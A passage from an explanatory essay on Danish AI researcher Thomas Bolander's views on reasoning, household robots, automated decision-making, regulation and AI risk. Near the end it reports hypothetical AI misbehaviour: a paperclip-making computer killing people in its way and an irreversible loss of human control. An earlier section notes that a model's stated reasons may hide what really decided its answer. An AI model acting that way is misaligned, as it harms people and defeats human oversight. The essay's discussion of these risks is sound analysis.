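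He was more guarded about the future. Asked where AI would be in five or ten years, he called the question slightly unfair, because few people in 2014 would have foreseen ChatGPT, and those who did might also have predicted many things that never happened. He expected computers to develop further as personal assistants that deal with people on human terms. He also said people don't really know AI's limitations. He did not discuss hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods fluently, or whether such models understand what they write. The 2023 slides don't cover either subject, so his views on them are not clear from these two sources.

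Mathematics is a clearer test of his 2018 position because it requires both reasoning and certainty. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that its AlphaProof system had solved three of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. People first translated the problems into a formal language. A neural network then proposed proof steps, a search procedure explored them, and Lean, a symbolic program, checked each step against fixed rules of logic.

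This supports Bolander's claim that guarantees must come from an explicit system, which here is Lean. Once Lean has accepted a proof, a reader need not trust the neural network that found it, and only has to make sure that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended.

The evidence on reasoning counts against him. In 2018, and again in the 2023 design, he assigned perception to networks and reasoning to logic. But in AlphaProof a trained network did the hard part, proposing the steps, although it still relied on search and on Lean. A year later, an advanced version of Google DeepMind's Gemini model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 olympiad without Lean, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Nobody had built the rules of logic into the model's weights. The remaining case for combining networks with logic rests more on checking answers than on reasoning. It is strongest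 where people can state exactly what a correct answer is, and no equivalent of Lean can certify, for example, that a hospital robot chose a good moment to speak.

### Robots in the home

Bolander's household robot has to work among people, where nobody can write down all the rules. In the 2024 interview he said it might be only a matter of time before one reached the market, but he could not tell whether this would take five, ten or twenty years. Amazon's warehouse robots do well because they work in a limited area. A robot in the wider world has to understand people and follow their norms, and he warned against underestimating how complex that is.

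He returned to the subject in his May 2026 article on humanoid robots, which also mentions Danish work on robots that can stack supermarket shelves. Bolander explained that a humanoid robot is one built to look and move like a person, though the likeness need not be close. His first example was Pepper, from 2014, which has movable arms, fingers, head and eyes, but wheels instead of legs. Cruise ships and sushi restaurants in Japan have used it. It is very weak, and he advised against making it carry anything much heavier than a table-tennis ball. He also said it could not catch one.

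His newer example was the G1, which the Chinese company Unitree introduced in 2024 and which the Danish Technological Institute also uses. According to the Czech magazine Technický týdeník, it is 127 centimetres tall, weighs 35 to 47 kilograms, and has 23 to 43 joints and a two-hour battery. Each arm can bear up to three kilograms, and the robot can have three-fingered hands that control their pressure. A G1 could therefore carry home the milk that Bolander wanted from the shop. It is less clear whether it could find the shop, buy the milk and put it in the right place in an unfamiliar kitchen. Bolander gave the difficulty of moving "flexibly and robustly" in the human world as a main reason he could not say how close the household robot was.

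Since then, robots have improved faster at running than at housework. Walia (2026), in *China is exploring humanoid robots for war*, reports that the humanoid Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in under nine seconds in Beijing, faster than Usain Bolt's world record of 9.58. Unitree updated the AI of its G1 humanoid in July, and the robot can now collect clothes, tidy cushions and load a dishwasher (Тітаренко, *Гуманоїд Unitree G1 тепер вміє прибирати у квартирі (але є нюанс)*, "The Unitree G1 humanoid can now clean a flat (but there's a catch)"). The title of the article's Spanish version adds that the robot is not yet ready for the home. The Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin likewise concluded in *Humanoide Roboter* (2026) that humanoids can dance, jump and fight but have not had their breakthrough in everyday work.

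One home robot is nevertheless for sale. Euronews (2025) reported in October that the company 1X would offer its humanoid Neo for $20,000, or $499 a month, to American homes in 2026 and to other markets by 2027. Neo can fold laundry, unload the dishwasher and water plants. Merritt (2026) added in *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* that it moves slowly, runs for four hours on a charge and still needs help.

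When a task is tricky, a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset takes over by remote control, according to Sandoval (2026) in *Humanoid home robots are on the market*. The operator can see whatever the robot sees in the customer's house, and 1X records the session so that the robot can learn from it. This is the cannonball method again: the company collects examples from many homes because nobody can write down the equations for tidying one. Another Chinese firm, UniX AI, claimed to Knutsson (2026), in *Home robot cooks, cleans and organizes your life*, that it was already testing its Panther robot in real homes and that the robot could manage whole daily routines without constant instructions.

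1X put a household robot on the market before the shortest period Bolander mentioned in 2024 had passed. But if a household robot must be able to cook, vacuum and change the beds in any home without a person at the controls, neither Neo nor the G1 qualifies yet, according to the reports on them.

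## How seriously does he take the risks of AI, and what should be done about them?

Bolander takes the risks of AI seriously, but he has concentrated on the harm existing systems can do: unexplainable decisions about people, cars that fail in unfamiliar situations, and companies that put profit before the common good. He wants people to stay involved in many decisions, and he wants both regulation and better technology. He has taken no known position on whether AI could wipe out humanity.

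### Handing decisions to machines

His fullest account of the risks is *What do we loose [sic] when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019), published in the Journal of Management and Governance. It is about decisions that organisations might give to machines, such as whether to grant a prisoner parole or what help to offer an unemployed person. Bolander compares only the quality of the decisions, leaving aside financial savings. He does not oppose such uses of AI, which can weigh far more options than a person and do so much faster. He worries that organisations will fully automate important decisions before researchers have reduced the technology's weaknesses, or without knowing that it has any.

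The speed and scale of AI can be a benefit. In his September 2017 lecture slides, Bolander noted that Facebook's users posted 300 million pictures a day and that checking them by hand would take 10,000 people working full time. Each person would have to judge about one picture a second.

The 2019 paper adds an example from the Danish company Corti, whose program monitors emergency calls and warns the call-taker when it detects signs of cardiac arrest. It misses some cases and raises quite a few false alarms. Even so, call-takers detect more cardiac arrests with the program than without it, though they also send a few extra ambulances. Using the program doesn't mean losing an explanation, since a person who suspects cardiac arrest from someone's voice and breathing couldn't say exactly which sounds led them to suspect it. The danger is that call-takers come to trust the program blindly and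 stop listening for themselves. Bolander blamed this kind of trust for two fatal Tesla crashes, in 2016 and 2019, in which the drivers had stopped watching the road.

He proposed that organisations using such systems should automate a task, wholly or partly, only if the quality stays at least as high by every measure, and that AI should always increase transparency, fairness and explainability. Taken literally, this test would rule out Corti's program, because the program sends out more ambulances unnecessarily. Bolander still approved of it, so in practice he weighed gains against losses.

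Bolander argued that driverless cars that crash less often than human drivers are not necessarily better if nobody can understand or explain their crashes. But if such cars would cut road deaths from 100 to 50, the 50 lives saved would be a strong reason not to wait for an explanation, even though engineers may need one to prevent the remaining deaths.

### Where the decisions go wrong

Bolander looks for faults in the data that go into a system, the algorithm that processes them, and the answer that comes out.

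Training data can leave out situations that matter. According to Bolander, the Tesla in the 2016 crash mistook the side of a semi-trailer for a highway sign it could drive under. Both are large rectangles with writing on them, and the autopilot's training had probably not covered lorries turning across its path. Training data can also lack a whole kind of information. In 2017 the cinema chain Nordisk Film and the IT University of Copenhagen trained a neural network to predict ticket sales from data such as a film's budget, cast, reviews and advance orders. Its predictions were much less accurate than those of the company's own experts, and Bolander pointed out that people, unlike the network, can watch a film and judge who will like it.

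Bolander's most serious example of bad data is a program that assessed how likely offenders were to reoffend on parole. It greatly overestimated the risk for black people and underestimated it for white people. He thought the most likely reason was racial bias in the historical data. Biased records can have this effect, but accurate records would not always remove it. Suppose a program's labels mean the same thing in two groups: 80 per cent of people labelled high-risk reoffend, and 20 per cent of those labelled low-risk do.

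| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| People who reoffend | 50 | 26 |
| High-risk label | 50, of whom 40 reoffend | 10, of whom 8 reoffend |
| Low-risk label | 50, of whom 10 reoffend | 90, of whom 18 reoffend |
| High-risk label among people who do not reoffend | 10 of 50 (20%) | 2 of 74 (3%) |

Among people who would not have reoffended, those in group A are about seven times as likely as those in group B to be labelled high-risk, even though every record in the example is correct. With better data, a parole board would still have to decide which kind of equality to prefer.

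The algorithm itself also causes problems, because it has to ignore details to find general patterns. To recognise a cat in any setting, a network must ignore the background. When the decision is about a person, the ignored details may be the ones that would make it fair. Including more details requires a larger model and data on more people, but an organisation has records on a limited number of people.

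The algorithm finds correlations, which need not be causal. The credit-scoring company Lenddo found that people who kept their phones charged were more creditworthy. Bolander questioned whether it was fair to refuse someone a loan for being bad at charging a phone.

Finally, many systems give only a verdict, with no reasons and no chance to discuss it. Bolander's objections to a project in the Danish government's AI strategy of March 2019 covered all three kinds of fault. The project was meant to help caseworkers choose the right support for unemployed people by analysing what had worked before. In the slides for a talk that September, *What do we lose when machines take the decisions?* (Bolander, 2019), he objected that the data might lack what a caseworker normally learns by talking to the person, and that the program would find patterns rather than causes and offer no explanation or dialogue.

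The last objection depends on how caseworkers use the program. The strategy kept the caseworkers, so an unemployed person could still ask them for reasons. But if they simply followed the program's advice, they would have few reasons to give. Bolander saw the same danger in Corti's case.

### Explaining a decision

The paper distinguishes "explainability of" a decision from "explainability by" the one who makes it. When a hedgehog crosses a busy street, biologists may be able to explain why, but the hedgehog cannot. A person who takes the same risk can usually name the main reasons and answer questions about them.

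In 2019, neural networks could not explain their own decisions. Instagram's image recognition had blocked a picture of a simnel cake, an Easter cake topped with marzipan balls, as unacceptable nudity. A tool called LIME can mark the parts of a picture that decided a classification, and Bolander expected it to mark the marzipan. But he thought people would probably need AI systems that could explain themselves before they could trust AI as they trust each other. Such systems seemed to him exceptionally hard to build without combining logic and language with learning and perception.

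This part of the paper has dated most. Language models now give reasons for their answers and discuss them, without the separate layer of logic that Bolander had in mind. But a model produces its explanation in the same way as the rest of its text, so a convincing explanation may leave out what determined the decision. A lender's system might refuse an applicant because of her phone's battery level but give low income as the reason. To detect this, someone would have to change the battery figure and see whether the decision changed. Outside checks like this are still necessary even when a system can give reasons for its decisions.

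Two of Bolander's other claims reflect the technology of the time. He wrote that Theory of Mind had not emerged in neural networks as they grew, and that existing techniques most likely could not train language models on pictures as well as text. Current models accept pictures and answer many questions about what other people believe. But poor records, missing categories and confusing correlation with cause can still lead to a bad decision, whatever method a system uses to learn from data.

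Bolander ended by recommending that organisations consider carefully whether the technology is good enough for full automation and, where it is not, either let people decide with advice from an algorithm or not automate at all. He also called for substantial research on explainability and on social and linguistic intelligence. Because the first recommendation depends on what the technology can do, it rules out full automation for fewer tasks today than it did in 2019.

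He has since taken part in research on the related question of whether people can challenge a decision made with AI. The project *Contestable Artificial Intelligence*, which runs from 2023 to 2026, aims to define, evaluate and communicate this "contestability" in health care, law and finance. An explanation helps a patient or loan applicant object to a decision, but they also need someone with the authority to reconsider it. DTU lists Bolander as a scientific participant in the project, not its leader, so he does not necessarily share its conclusions.

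### Profit, regulation and car mirrors

By March 2024 Bolander was also discussing the companies leading AI development. He told DTU that without the resources of firms such as OpenAI and Google, AI would probably be less advanced, and people might not have discovered how much it could do. But he asked whether they would work for the common good or let money decide whether they compromised on morality. He also saw reason to worry that AI was developing too fast for society to adapt, and said that technology sometimes does damage before anyone notices.

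Employment is one area where society has to adapt. In lectures in 2017 and 2019, Bolander quoted a Stanford University study's prediction that AI would replace tasks rather than jobs in the near term, and would create new kinds of jobs. In 2017 he added that there was still room for people, partly because they were better than AI at conversation. Language models have since narrowed that gap.

On regulation, he said people must set themselves high standards because they do not fully know what they are dealing with. He said a model that acts in a racist or sexist way has shortcomings and "we must pull it back and reassess it". Two of his earlier lectures had featured Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which began posting racist messages soon after its release on Twitter in March 2016. Microsoft took it offline within a day.

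Microsoft could withdraw Tay because it ran the chatbot on its own computers. A developer that lets people download a model cannot recall the copies. Bolander also did not say how much bad behaviour should trigger a withdrawal. A model with hundreds of millions of users will give some offensive answers, so a rule based on a single offensive answer would remove every such model from the market.

Bolander thought that AI would probably need both legal restrictions and technical solutions. He asked DTU's readers to imagine that cars had no side or rear-view mirrors and many drivers had accidents when reversing or changing lanes. Lawmakers could forbid both manoeuvres, or engineers could invent mirrors. For a parole system, using both approaches could mean that the law prevents a machine from deciding alone while researchers work on better explanations.

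The comparison makes the technical half look easier than Bolander had found it. An engineer can see that a mirror removes a blind spot, but after Instagram blocked the cake, Bolander wrote that the only remedy was to train the network on more labelled pictures and "hope for the best". In 2024 he called such faults teething problems, though in 2019 he had described the trade-off between flexibility and control as fundamental and unavoidable. The two views are compatible if developers can fix particular faults but cannot guarantee that none remain.

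Bolander also gave users some responsibility. He said that if AI takes over many mental tasks, people will have to keep their brains active, just as those who sit at a computer all day have to find ways to exercise. He still considered the technology worth developing, partly because it could help doctors diagnose and treat patients.

### Commissions and the EU AI Act

Bolander has served on several bodies that advise on technology. He was a member of the SIRI Commission. According to his 2017 slides, the politician Ida Auken and IDA, the Danish engineers' association, founded it. Neither Bolander nor DTU describes the commission's recommendations or his part in them. He and Mikkel Flyverbom, a professor at Copenhagen Business School (CBS), were also members of the TechDK Kommissionen, a commission under the professional association Djøf.

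In 2022 the Danish government appointed Flyverbom to chair its expert group on tech giants (CBS, 2022), and DTU reported that October that Bolander had joined. The group's *Democratic Control over Big Tech Business Models* (2023) recommended limits on the companies' collection of personal data and on the features they use to keep people on their services. Its *Tech-giganternes rolle som digital infrastruktur* ("The tech giants' role as digital infrastructure") (2024) sets out seven principles.

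DataEthics.eu, in *The Concrete Advice We Gave The Government on Big Tech*, summarises the group's later advice to buy European, build more services in Europe, and start pilot projects in municipalities and schools that depend on Microsoft and Google. In the 2024 interview Bolander shared the group's concern about powerful private companies, but he did not mention European alternatives or limits on data collection.

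His contribution to the EU's AI Act is equally hard to identify, because DTU states that he gave feedback on it but not what he recommended. The Act has been taking effect in stages since 2024. According to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026), the European Commission has had the power since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules for these models also apply to companies based outside the EU if they offer them on the EU market.

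The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that organisations make with high-risk AI. The organisation must provide the explanation, so in Bolander's terms the law requires explainability of the decision but does not require the machine to explain itself.

### Timelines, superintelligence and extinction

In the 2014 interview with MIRI, Bolander said it might take 20 to 50 years (until 2034 to 2064) before hospital robots had any kind of general Theory of Mind. He reasoned that researchers first had to understand the concept, then formalise it, reduce the computation it required, and build it into a robot. Language models have weakened this reasoning, because they learned to answer many questions about beliefs without anyone completing these steps. In 2024 he declined to give a date for household robots. Neither statement forecasts artificial general intelligence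 (AGI), since a robot could understand hospital staff or cook dinner without matching people at everything.

Bolander came closest to such a forecast in September 2017, when he told his audience that human-like intelligence was still far off. He gave no date or definition. He also expected commercial successes to come from specialised systems for a long time, but the success of ChatGPT five years later went against this expectation. He was certain that AI would change daily life at least as much as the computer and the internet had. In November 2019, he asked his audience for a date but put none of his own on the slides.

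In the 2019 paper, Bolander argued that expecting machines to become more intelligent than people sooner or later assumes a single scale of intelligence. Chess is easier for computers than driving, and driving is easier than small talk, while for most people the order is the reverse. He even thought it conceivable that people would always be better than machines at using natural language. His argument is a good reason to distrust any prediction of a single date when machines will overtake people. But machines could still surpass people at one task after another, and a system might be dangerous after surpassing them at only a few, such as hacking or persuasion.

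Bolander's trade-off between flexibility and control extends to intelligence, so the more intelligent a system is, the less people can control it. People who fear a superintelligence often start from a similar claim, but he concluded only that people still want proof that systems such as databases and electronic voting behave correctly.

He has also prepared material on more dramatic stories. An appendix to the 2017 slides covers two negotiating chatbots that had drifted into repeating phrases like "to me to me to me". Bolander put coverage from Politiken and the New York Post next to the researchers' sober explanation that training both programs had led them away from human language. Another slide is titled "Exponential growth and the singularity", a reference to the hypothetical point at which technological progress runs out of control, but has no written comment.

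Bolander does not discuss the risk of human extinction in the 2019 paper or in either interview, although MIRI's interviewer did not ask about it. The two best-known open letters on AI risk appeared in 2023. One called for a pause in training the most powerful systems, and the other called for making the risk of extinction a global priority. He mentions neither in the 2024 interview, and his view of them is unknown.

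Other Danish commentators emphasise different risks. Andersson (2026), in *Derfor frygter de, der bygger AI, for menneskehedens fremtid* ("Why those who build AI fear for the future of humanity"), stresses extinction and quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic who puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within ten years at more than 10 per cent. That figure is a personal judgement, with no record of similar events to test it against, and Hubinger considers the risk from current models low. Thore Husfeldt, who studies algorithms at the IT University of Copenhagen, worries more about human misuse. He told Arildsen (2019), in *Skal vi frygte kunstig intelligens?* ("Should we fear artificial intelligence?"), that he feared total surveillance by people whose values he does not share more than machines with values of their own. But AI could do great harm even without a malicious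 user. In Husfeldt's own example, a computer ordered to make a million paperclips might kill people because they could get in its way. Bolander emphasises faults in working systems, which lawmakers and engineers can act on now, but that approach depends on their having time to correct their mistakes. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment research at OpenAI whom Andersson also quotes, fears an irreversible loss of control, after which it would be too late to withdraw a model and reassess it.
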